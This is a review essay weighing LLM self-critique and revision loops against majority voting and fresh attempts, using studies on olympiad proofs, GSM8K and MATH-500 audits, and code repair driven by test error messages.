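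The evaluator's bug reports are better evidence because they show what was wrong with work the generator had submitted as finished. In a later run, which took about four hours and $124, the system built a music production program. The evaluator first reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. After the generator revised the program, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Someone reading the code might miss such faults, but anyone using the program would find them within minutes.

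By then the engineer had moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, stopped dividing the work into short sprints, and kept the evaluator only for a check at the end. He found that the evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone, but still helped on parts of the build at the edge of the model's ability. That fits the balance between repair and damage, because revision has little to repair when nearly all the drafts are right. It also means that a finding about a critic's value may not hold for later models. All of this rests on a handful of runs and one person's taste, and that person had also built the system.

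### Proofs

Defenders of the loop have their most impressive results in mathematical proof. Unlike the school mathematics problems on which the loop failed, a proof has no final number for a majority vote to count. One bad step can invalidate an otherwise sound proof, and a reader can point to that step. The usual test is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

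Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which one model plays every part, without web access or tools:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer, and asks for an honest partial result where the model can't find a full one.
2. The model reviews its solution and improves it, before anyone else has commented.
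3. The same model, now with a grader's instructions, checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. It must not repair anything. It classes each problem as a critical error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, or as a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. It skips whatever depends on a critical error. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion and reads on.
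4. Optionally, the model goes over the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution in the light of the report, and the process returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to make it harder to misread, as the author of a paper would after a referee's mistake.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution once it has passed the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

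The grader's prompt gives inferring $A - C > B - D$ from $A > B$ and $C > D$ as an example of a critical error. If $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are 5, 4, 3 and 1, the inference would make 2 greater than 3. A model that has just made this error in the middle of a long proof may well catch it when its only task is to check lines.

Huang and Yang restart the whole procedure until a run succeeds. With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), they report correct solutions to five of the six problems of IMO 2025. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had earlier had each of these models write 32 solutions per problem and choose the one it judged best. Human graders gave the chosen solutions between 21% and 38% of the marks. MathArena later ran Huang and Yang's procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, which took place after they had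 published their code. The procedure scored 94.5% and the model alone 57.7%, which would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among the 434 human contestants.

The 32 solutions are a much better baseline than a single draft, but they probably took far less compute than the loop. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of the pipeline involves around 20 rounds and that a hard problem may need as many as 100 runs, or thousands of calls.

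Huang and Yang themselves explain step 2 mainly by a limit on thinking tokens rather than by criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens in one call, which they judge too few for a typical IMO problem. The first attempt nearly always used them all, and the second call gave the model another 32,768. Even if the loop only adds thinking, as a sceptic could conclude from this, fresh attempts can't add the same kind, because each one stops at the same limit. If a proof takes 60,000 tokens to work out, no number of separate 32,000-token attempts will produce it, but a model that can return to its own unfinished work has a chance.

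The pipeline did much worse on harder problems. Dang and colleagues note that on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 olympiad-style problems, the pipeline's own grader gave full marks to a solution for 28 problems, while expert graders awarded 24% of the marks. The generator revises until the grader finds no more errors, and since the two are usually the same model, the result can be a proof with a fatal flaw that neither detects, a trap the paper calls a cognitive well.

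Their remedy keeps the rounds of grading and revision, but also extracts the doubtful steps from the proof and has fresh copies of the model try both to prove and to disprove each one separately. It scored 87.6% on the same set with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 a problem, and 85.7% with Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 23.8% for a single call to Claude. An automatic grader with access to reference solutions assigned these scores, and Dang and colleagues found its grades close to those of human experts on two earlier runs. A loop can therefore do very well on hard proofs, though this one also includes fresh attempts at individual steps.

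### Training a model to use its own criticism

Another answer to an unreliable critic is to train a better one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained a verifier on proofs scored by mathematicians and added a check on whether the flaws it named were real. They then trained the generator to write proofs that the verifier would pass, and rewarded it for reporting faults in its own proofs.

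Shao and colleagues tested sequential refinement on 31 candidate problems for IMO 2024. The model wrote a proof and an assessment of it. If the assessment was less than perfect, the model received both and tried again, for up to eight attempts. The researchers ran 32 such threads on each problem. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts, and the proofs that the model rated highest were well above that average. Like Huang and Yang, they attribute the benefit partly to a limit on length. On hard problems the model could detect faults in its proof but had too little of its 128,000-token limit left to fix them all.

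The project's own verifier scored the proofs in this test, by majority vote over 32 readings. This is a weakness because a generator trained to satisfy a verifier is more likely than most to make the mistakes that verifier misses. Human experts marked the contest problems, where the model solved five of the six problems of IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, an American university contest on which the best human score that year was 90. But Shao and colleagues used a much larger search for the contests. It starts with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then revises each of the best 64 proofs in eight ways, producing 512 new proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. Dang and colleagues put the cost at around $3,000 a problem. Because the search included so many parallel attempts, we can't tell from the contest scores how much revision contributed.

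QED-Nano gives a cleaner comparison with a much smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters against DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, raised its score on the full IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 57% by letting it work in repeated passes, with up to 2 million tokens per problem. They also trained one version to write a proof in a single stretch and another to work in cycles, in which it reasoned for a while, summarised its progress, then continued from the problem and the summary alone. The two versions did about equally well on a single pass. Over repeated passes, the second was ahead at every turn, and its lead was largest within the first three turns, the number it had practised in training.

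Models can therefore learn, in part through training, to benefit from another round. Madaan and colleagues used models that had not been trained to do this, so their flat results in mathematics may understate what repeated critique and revision can do now.

### Nemotron at IMO 2026

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, gives the most detailed round-by-round record of a proof search. It describes a system that officially entered IMO 2026 and scored 30 points out of 42, one more than needed for gold. The system works entirely in ordinary mathematical prose, with no proof-checking software.

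The system uses three checkpoints (separately trained versions) of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. In the first round, each checkpoint makes 16 attempts with each of eight prompts, which suggest different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for counterexamples, for a total of 384 proofs. A panel of two checkpoints scores and critiques each proof, and accepts it only if all 16 of the panel's judgements are favourable. If the panel accepts nothing, the system takes the 16 highest-ranked proofs found so far, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and has every checkpoint write four revisions of each proof, 192 in all. The revisions join the pool, and the search continues for at most eight rounds. If there are several finalists, all three checkpoints grade them again to choose the one to submit.

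Because the pool keeps every earlier proof, a bad revision ranks low and does no lasting damage. The harm rate, which worsens the output of a simple loop, hardly matters here unless the panel wrongly prefers the worse proof.

Moshkov and colleagues tested the method on 30 development problems. The table gives the number of problems with an accepted proof after each round, and the marks that a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave to the accepted proofs, out of a possible 210. The single checkpoint is the one that did best when working alone:

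| After round | Single checkpoint: accepted | Marks | Ensemble of three: accepted | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 47 | 13 | 91 |
| 2 | 12 | 82 | 23 | 160 |
| 3 | 16 | 109 | 24 | 167 |
| 4 | 20 | 137 | 24 | 167 |
| 5 | 20 | 137 | 24 | 167 |
| 6 | 22 | 151 | 25 | 167 |
| 7 | 22 | 151 | 25 | 167 |
| 8 | 23 | 152 | 25 | 167 |

On its face, this is the best evidence for revising more than once. The single checkpoint more than tripled its accepted proofs, from 7 to 23, and more than half of the increase came after the second round. The ensemble went from 13 to 25, with nearly all of the gain in the first two rounds. In both cases, though, the search on the last problem stopped at a proof that the jury gave little or no credit. The single checkpoint's 23rd problem added one mark out of seven, and the ensemble's 25th added none.

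### What the rounds added

The contest results are weaker evidence for the loop. The system earned full marks on four problems, but for three of them (Problems 1, 4 and 5) the winning proof came from the first round, before any generator had seen a critique. It solved those three by sampling many proofs and picking a good one. Only Problem 2 needed a revision, and the search had generated 227 million tokens by the time it found that proof, compared with 5.6 million for Problem 1.

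Still, that one revision may have decided the medal. The system had 23 points without Problem 2 and needed 29 for gold, so it needed the second round unless its best first-round proof of Problem 2 would have earned at least six of the seven points. The submitted proof of Problem 6 got one point, but Moshkov and colleagues let the search continue after the deadline, and the eighth round produced a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially gave four.

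These results don't show that revision beats spending the same tokens on more first attempts. Moshkov and colleagues didn't run that comparison over the full search, but they did try doubling the first round. With 128 attempts per problem from their best single checkpoint, the top-ranked proofs for the 30 problems earned 135 marks. With 256 attempts, they earned 139, and the number of accepted problems rose from 13 to 14 (under a looser rule than the one used for the table above). Eight rounds of 128 attempts with the same checkpoint reached 180 marks, including marks the jury gave to the best available proof for each problem without an accepted one. If each further doubling of first attempts had added another four marks, eight times the original 128 attempts would have earned about 147.

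That is a large gap, and I think it counts in favour of revision, but I extrapolated it from a single doubling. The later rounds also have to read and criticise proofs as well as write them, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal compute. A more serious problem is that Moshkov and colleagues chose the 30 problems with the help of an earlier run of the same kind of search. They included ten "hard" problems because that run had first solved them between the third round and the eighth. A set chosen this way is bound to show late rounds helping and to make a single round of fresh attempts look weak.

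Direct comparisons at equal compute exist for problems with short answers, but their results conflict. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that continuing one line of reasoning beats majority voting over parallel attempts across several families of open models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a 30-question mathematics competition. It also reports that the instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems and improve on them.

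The fairest test on proofs so far is in Hasan, Jain and Samin's *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026). They gave four models 57 olympiad problems, 35 of them from 2026 contests, and allowed eight blocks of 200,000 output tokens per problem. A model could use all eight blocks in one long session of alternating critique and revision, as in Self-Refine, or divide them among two, four or eight fresh attempts.

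Suppose a fresh attempt has a chance $q$ of producing a correct proof within one block, and suppose that each further block of a long session is worth no more than another fresh attempt. The chance of success within $K$ blocks is then $1-(1-q)^K$, and $N$ separate attempts of $K$ blocks each succeed with probability

$$1-(1-q)^{NK}.$$

Only the total number of blocks matters. With $q = 0.1$ and eight blocks, the chance of success is 57% however the model divides them. A long session does better only if its early blocks produce something that later ones can use, such as a sound idea for a proof that the model hasn't yet written out in full.

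Hasan and colleagues measured this by giving each model a correct idea, in a sketch of at most 25 words, and seeing how long it took to complete the proof. GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 runs within one block and only six more in the next seven, so it hardly needs the extra length once it has the idea. For the two GPT models, the results without sketches stayed close to the formula, so continuing and starting again worked about equally well. Claude Opus 4.8 often needed more than one block to turn an idea into a proof, so its unfinished sessions were worth continuing. For its single long sessions, the formula's prediction of the number of solved runs was off by about 7 out of 171 on average, while a forecast that allowed for slow completion was off by about 3.

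If anything, the test favors fresh attempts. Hasan and colleagues counted a group of attempts as a success if any one was correct, but a user would still have to find the correct one among up to eight proofs.

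## Second view: the same tokens do more as fresh attempts

People who hold this view can accept that a revised answer often beats the first draft, but they ask what the same tokens could have achieved if used differently. They argue that generating more text raises accuracy even without critique. In Mirzaei's measurements, a small model got 70.1% of school arithmetic problems right in one sampled attempt and 80.9% by majority vote over sixteen. A revision loop also generates far more text than one attempt. Three rounds of Self-Refine took seven calls and about six times the tokens on the same problems. A gain over a single attempt could therefore come entirely from the extra text, so it doesn't show that the critique helped.

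To separate the two effects, write $a$ for a method's accuracy, $c$ for its cost in tokens, $V(c)$ for the accuracy of majority voting at that cost, and $c_1$ for the cost of one attempt. Then

$$a - V(c_1) = [V(c) - V(c_1)] + [a - V(c)].$$

The first bracket is the gain from the extra tokens without any criticism, and the second is the gain or loss from the method itself. In one of Mirzaei's tests, three copies of the same small model read and answered each other's solutions over two rounds. They scored 74.0%, 3.9 points above a single attempt. Voting with the same number of tokens scored 79.2%. The apparent gain of 3.9 points therefore combines a 9.1-point gain from the extra tokens with a 5.2-point loss from the debate.

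### Two earlier audits

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that several well-known gains had depended on the answer key. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the key and ended the loop as soon as they matched, so no right answer went back for revision and the harm rate was zero by construction. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, its accuracy after two rounds was 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. Blind guessing would explain most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model that started at 75.8%, guessed among the options it hadn't yet tried, and learned each time whether it was right would have reached 87.9% after two guesses.

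Huang and colleagues also checked one of Self-Refine's best results, on the task of writing a text that includes 20 to 30 required words. The original first prompt did not clearly ask for all of the words, but the critique did. When they put that request in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words in a single call, compared with 61.1% after seven calls with the original prompts. Revising the better draft lowered its coverage to 75.1%. Much of the original gain evidently came from an instruction that the model first received in the critique, so Self-Refine's results on this task are weaker evidence for revision than they first appear.

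*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared a range of methods on a common budget of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Majority voting usually won. The clearest exception was Tree of Thoughts, which searches over partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. On the Game of 24, it beat voting by a wide margin with GPT-4 but lost with GPT-3.5. The paper also tested GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 approved 99.2% of its right answers but recognised only 15.6% of its wrong ones, so a revision loop that relied on its judgment would leave most wrong answers unrevised.

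The same paper works out when voting helps. Suppose that each attempt at a question is right with probability $p$, and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. The majority of an odd number $n$ of attempts is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each independent attempt is right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 68% of the time with five attempts and 79% with fifteen. For $p = 0.4$, the figures are 32% and 21%. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. But where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, only a good revision could help, which is the best reason to expect revision to beat fresh attempts in some cases.

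### Seven methods at their own cost

Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset and reported no margins of error, so some of the differences they found could be due to chance. In July 2026, Mirzaei reran the comparison with seven methods on the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. Each version answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Mirzaei tested only four of the methods on the largest version, so there were 36 comparisons in all.

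The baseline is a curve showing how accurate voting is at different token counts. The model makes 16 independent attempts at each question. To estimate the result for six attempts, for example, a program draws six of the 16 at random, takes their vote and adds up their tokens, and repeats this 200 times. Mirzaei then counts every token a method generates, including critiques and verdicts, and compares the method with voting at the same token count. With the smallest model on GSM8K, Self-Refine generated 1,784 tokens per question, almost exactly as many as six attempts, so it had to beat a vote of six.

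Two of the seven methods make a single attempt, one of them after writing a plan. Reflexion asks the model whether its answer is correct and, if the model says no, has it reflect on what went wrong and try again. Mirzaei added a forced version that always retries three times. In best-of-8, the model picks one of its own eight attempts. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of voting at the same cost, in points, with a dagger where the difference is statistically reliable:

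| Method | Calls | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan, then solve | 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Self-Refine | 7 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7† | −5.1 | −3.6† | −6.3† |
| Reflexion | 1 to 10 | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Reflexion, forced | 7 | −5.0 | −9.0† | −5.3† | −4.2 | −5.5† | −10.1† |
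| Best-of-8, model picks | 9 | −7.7† | −8.1† | −4.9 | −14.1† | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | 9 | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |

No method did reliably better than voting, and ten comparisons were reliably worse. The daggers correct for the number of methods tested in each column, but correcting for all 36 tests at once leaves only two daggers. I find the direction of the differences more persuasive than the daggers. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-8 did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons. Mirzaei grouped these three only after seeing the results, but a grouping fixed in advance, with debate in place of best-of-8, also lost all 16 of its comparisons. Mirzaei also counted only generated tokens, which favours the loops.

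Self-Refine's results are odd in one respect. In five of the six settings, it ended with exactly the accuracy of a single greedy attempt (one in which the model always takes its most probable next token), at about five to six times the tokens:

| Setting | Single greedy attempt | Tokens | Self-Refine | Tokens | Voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 292 | 72.0% | 1,784 | 78.3% |
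| 1.5B, MATH | 47.3% | 566 | 47.3% | 3,467 | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 295 | 83.3% | 1,436 | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH | 61.3% | 550 | 58.7% | 2,705 | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 291 | 88.7% | 1,374 | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH | 66.7% | 543 | 66.7% | 2,627 | 73.0% |

The five exact ties probably mean that the revisions rarely changed whether an answer was right, rather than that repairs and damage cancelled out each time. If so, the recovery rate and the harm rate were both close to zero, and Self-Refine lost to voting mainly because its extra tokens fixed almost no wrong answers, not because it ruined good ones.

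The set-up favours voting because Mirzaei limited each call to 1,024 tokens, and some solutions to MATH-500 broke off before they reached an answer. A vote can ignore a few unfinished attempts, but a method that works on a single solution has no others to fall back on. With the 7B model, every method and every baseline attempt produced a readable answer on 109 of the 150 MATH-500 questions. On those, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer reliable, while best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 ahead, a reliable gain. The 109 are the shorter and easier questions, so neither analysis is clearly right, but the finding that nothing beat voting holds only for the full set.

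### Judging against counting

Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test, because the last step can change while everything before it stays the same. Mirzaei took the eight attempts that the model had just judged and counted their answers instead. The first column below, from the separate pool of 16 attempts, shows what one attempt achieves on average:

| Setting | One sampled attempt | Model picks from eight | Vote over the same eight |
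|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

For the two smaller models, the judge's pick was about as good as a random attempt, and on one benchmark it was worse. The smallest model chose the first candidate about three-quarters of the time, whatever it contained. These models could produce a right answer among eight attempts but couldn't identify it. Choosing the most common answer doesn't require the model to judge which one is right.

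At 7B the gap falls to two points or less, which is within the noise. It falls mainly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. On GSM8K, the judge disagreed with the majority on 30 of 150 questions at 1.5B and on 8 at 7B. When they disagreed and one of them was right, it was usually the majority. Mirzaei sees no sign that judging would overtake counting in a larger model, but at 7B there were only eleven questions across both benchmarks where the two disagreed and one was right, and the judge got three of them. The prompt also told the judge to reply with only the number of the best solution. A current reasoning model would work through the candidates before choosing, and the experiment didn't test how well that works.

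### The loop that never started

Reflexion scored well with the smallest model because it never ran a second round. The method retries only if the model judges its answer wrong, and the 1.5B model judged its answer correct on all 300 questions, though it was wrong on 26% of those from GSM8K and 54% of those from MATH-500. Mirzaei was therefore in effect measuring a single attempt followed by a short verdict. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K, the best result in its column relative to voting, because it used so few tokens. The forced version, which did retry, scored 71.3% with nearly four times as many tokens.

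With the 3B model, the same code retried at least once on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions, and it scored slightly below voting on both. Mirzaei suggests that anyone who tests such a loop should report how often it runs, because someone who saw only the final accuracies would conclude that reflection helps small models but not larger ones.

### Refining over resampling

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their method starts with eight independent attempts and takes each through four rounds. In each round the model continues or rewrites its solution, criticises the result and then corrects it. A vote over the eight final answers decides. They tested four open models of up to 8 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks and compared the method with a vote over eight unrevised attempts. These are the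 scores on MATH-500:

| Model | Vote over eight attempts | Vote after four rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 81.6% |

Refinement and voting start with the same number of attempts but use different amounts of compute. Eight unrevised attempts take eight calls. Refining each one four times, at three calls a round, adds 96, for a total of 104. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the number of samples, not the compute, and that their efficiency figures don't replace an equal-budget comparison with voting. From their published compute differences, I estimate that refinement used about 34 times as much compute as voting for the smallest model.

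In their own ablation, too, the critique accounted for little of the gain. When they dropped the criticism but kept the rewriting and correcting, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH-500, so the explicit critique added only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain. It added a larger share on AMC, an American school contest, at five of the 15 points, but that is a difference of only two questions, each worth 2.5 points.

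The starting score for that model looks low, too. In Mirzaei's experiment, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 47.3% on 150 of these problems in one greedy attempt, against 26.2% here. Voting over eight attempts raised that to 58.0%, the same score refinement reached with 104 calls. Bilal and colleagues may have used the version without instruction tuning. If so, some of the gain could come from getting a poorly prompted model to finish its answers properly, much as Self-Refine's critique supplied an instruction missing from the first prompt.

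Bilal and colleagues illustrate the method with a geometry problem whose answer is 28°. The critic objects to the second-round solution and proposes the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The corrector does not use the equation. It starts again and gets 28°, the same answer as before the objection. The researchers present this as a success because the new derivation is sounder. But the critique was mathematically wrong, and the improvement came from solving the problem again.

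They argue that more votes would not have closed the gap. On AIME 2024, a harder American contest, they grouped attempts by the similarity of their text. Two attempts fell into about 1.2 groups on average, and 32 attempts into only 2.5. They infer that extra samples mostly repeat earlier ones, so it makes sense to improve the existing attempts instead. But voting works without new ideas as long as the right answer is the most common one, so repetition is harmless unless the repeated answer is wrong. Giving voting the compute of 104 calls would settle the matter, but they did not run that test.

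### Larger models

The strongest equal-budget result for refinement is in *The Sequential Edge*, where it beat voting in 43 of 45 settings with five open models. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% after six successive steps and 30.0% by a vote over six separate attempts. Both methods had a limit of 24,576 tokens in total, but each separate attempt had to finish within 4,096. I suspect many of those attempts ran out of tokens, since problems at this level often need longer working, whereas a chain of six steps could continue from where the last one stopped. That would be a real advantage wherever a provider limits the length of an answer, as it was for Huang and Yang's olympiad proofs, but it wouldn't show that criticism beats fresh attempts that have enough tokens to finish.

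*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models and found that fresh attempts did better than successive revisions in both mathematics and programming. Voting over the successive answers in a chain did not close the gap. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left accuracy unchanged, so the longer input was not the cause. The gap arose because the successive answers were too alike. On one problem, for example, Qwen3-14B gave the answer 147 in both its seventh and eighth rounds, with nearly the same text, when the correct answer was 735. Models that could see their earlier solutions also thought much less before answering, using fewer than 2,000 tokens on average once there were several solutions in the prompt.

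That last finding matters because the comparison matched the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. The chain therefore used fewer tokens than the fresh attempts and might do better with an equal number. When it received error messages from all the tests, including those normally hidden from the model, it caught up with the fresh attempts for two of the three models.

No published test seems to compare critique and revision with voting on the strongest models of 2026 when both use the same number of tokens. Hasan and colleagues' olympiad experiment, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, is the closest, but it left out picking the correct attempt. So far, the evidence that fresh attempts do better for the same number of tokens comes mainly from small models doing mathematics.

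### Work that no one can put to a vote

Mirzaei says explicitly that the loop faces its strongest competitor in mathematics. Essays, proofs and codebases can't be put to a vote. Fresh attempts are still possible, but someone or something has to choose among them, and the small models chose badly.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write programs, check them and revise them, and tested it on 456 hard competitive programming problems. With 160,000 tokens per problem, the model solved about 49% by repeatedly revising one program and about 45% by choosing among independent programs. The weak point was choosing among the programs. In a separate test with an earlier version of the model, at least one of eight attempts was correct for about 54% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for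 only 48%.

Revision did better here with the same number of tokens, but the result has limits. The independent programs all came from this model, which solved about 34% of the problems on a single attempt, while a version that learned to check and to write programs in separate stages solved about 38%. Better first attempts might therefore have narrowed revision's four-point lead. Revision also stopped improving at about 55%, after some 500,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues reached 61% only by running 16 separate chains of revision and choosing among their programs, which took 7.6 million tokens per problem.

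*WybeCoder* (2026) used GPT-5 to write formally verified programs and tested how best to divide a fixed number of model calls between continuing one attempt and starting a second. For a plain agent that worked step by step, starting a second attempt became the better choice after 22 calls, while for a system that split the task into subgoals, continuing the first attempt was worthwhile for up to 1,200 calls.

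## Third view: outside evidence does the work

People who hold this view think a round of revision is worth doing when it brings in a fact that the model lacked when it wrote the draft. Code is the clearest case, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. The view also explains why, in mathematics, new attempts often do as well as revision without outside evidence. A model that criticises its own solution has no more information about the right answer than it would have on a new attempt.

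In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave a model a search engine or a code interpreter so it could check its draft before revising it. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a model run its own program, explain the code in plain language, and revise the code if the explanation didn't fit the task.

The claim also applies beyond code. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared two verifiers on reasoning and planning tasks. With a sound verifier, one that judges every answer correctly, accuracy rose with each round until it levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply on most tasks when the model verified its own answers, though it improved slightly on a block-stacking task.

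### Sending back the error message

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested about the simplest loop possible on seven models. A program runs the model's code against the benchmark's tests. If the code fails, the model receives the problem, its last attempt and the raw error message, and tries again, up to four times. The benchmarks were HumanEval (164 short Python problems) and 257 problems from MBPP, a similar set. The table gives the percentage solved:

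| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After one repair | After two | After four | MBPP, first attempt | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 88.3 |
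| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 92.2 |

On HumanEval, the seven models' first attempts failed 229 times in all. The first round of repair fixed 78 of these (34%), the second fixed 21 of the remaining 151 (14%), the third fixed 16 of 130 (12%) and the fourth fixed 4 of 114 (4%).

Repair success depended on how much the error message revealed. The models fixed about 77% of the HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, where the message practically contains the repair, and about 66% of those with a syntax error. They fixed only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns the wrong output. An assertion error shows that something is wrong but not where, and it was the most common failure for every model.

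Some of the largest gains came from drafts whose main fault may have been their form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but Arimbur notes that its reasoning sometimes got mixed with its code when the scoring program extracted the answer, which lowered its first score. Gemini 2.5 Flash's low first score on MBPP may have a similar cause. It started at 63.8%, whereas the older GPT-4o started at 91.5% in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The two studies used different prompts and selections of problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the error messages may have supplied something that Arimbur's first prompt left out, as the critique did in Self-Refine's task of writing with required words.

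### The same tests gave the feedback and the grade

Arimbur's loop used the benchmark's own tests both to produce the error messages and to grade the result. A program left the loop as soon as it passed, so revision could never break a correct program. This guaranteed a harm rate of zero, as in the earlier experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. Every model improved, but that can't show that revision is safe.

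The model may also have already seen errors from all the tests used for grading, so its program could pass those tests and fail on other cases. On MBPP, Chen, Lin and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the model one of each problem's three tests and keeping the other two for grading. The objection matters less for a team whose test suite already defines what a program must do, because the team has those tests while it is revising.

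Using the same tests doesn't bias the comparison of accuracy with fresh attempts, because Arimbur counted five independent samples as a success if any of them passed. The comparison of cost is less fair. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling, but the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling apparently drew all five samples even for problems it had solved on the first try. The last column below is a rough estimate of what resampling would have cost if it had stopped too:

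| Model | Solved by repair | Tokens | Solved by five fresh attempts | Tokens | Estimated tokens with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 | 66,000 |

The estimate assumes that the first fresh sample fails as often as the repair loop's first draft, and that every problem it fails then uses all five samples. Even with the second assumption, which is pessimistic, resampling takes less compute than repair for all four models. Repair solved only four more problems than resampling with Llama 3.3 70B and six more with Scout, and it solved five fewer with the 8B model. Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of temperature,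 because the repair loop always took the most probable next token and resampling did not.

### A reason to stop, and a clue

A test run produces a pass-or-fail result, which determines whether the loop continues, and a message about what went wrong. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) illustrates how much the pass-or-fail result matters, using models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. On average over five runs, Llama 3.2 3B solved 76.6 of the 164 HumanEval problems alone and 94.0 with up to three rounds of revision, in a loop that stopped when the program passed.

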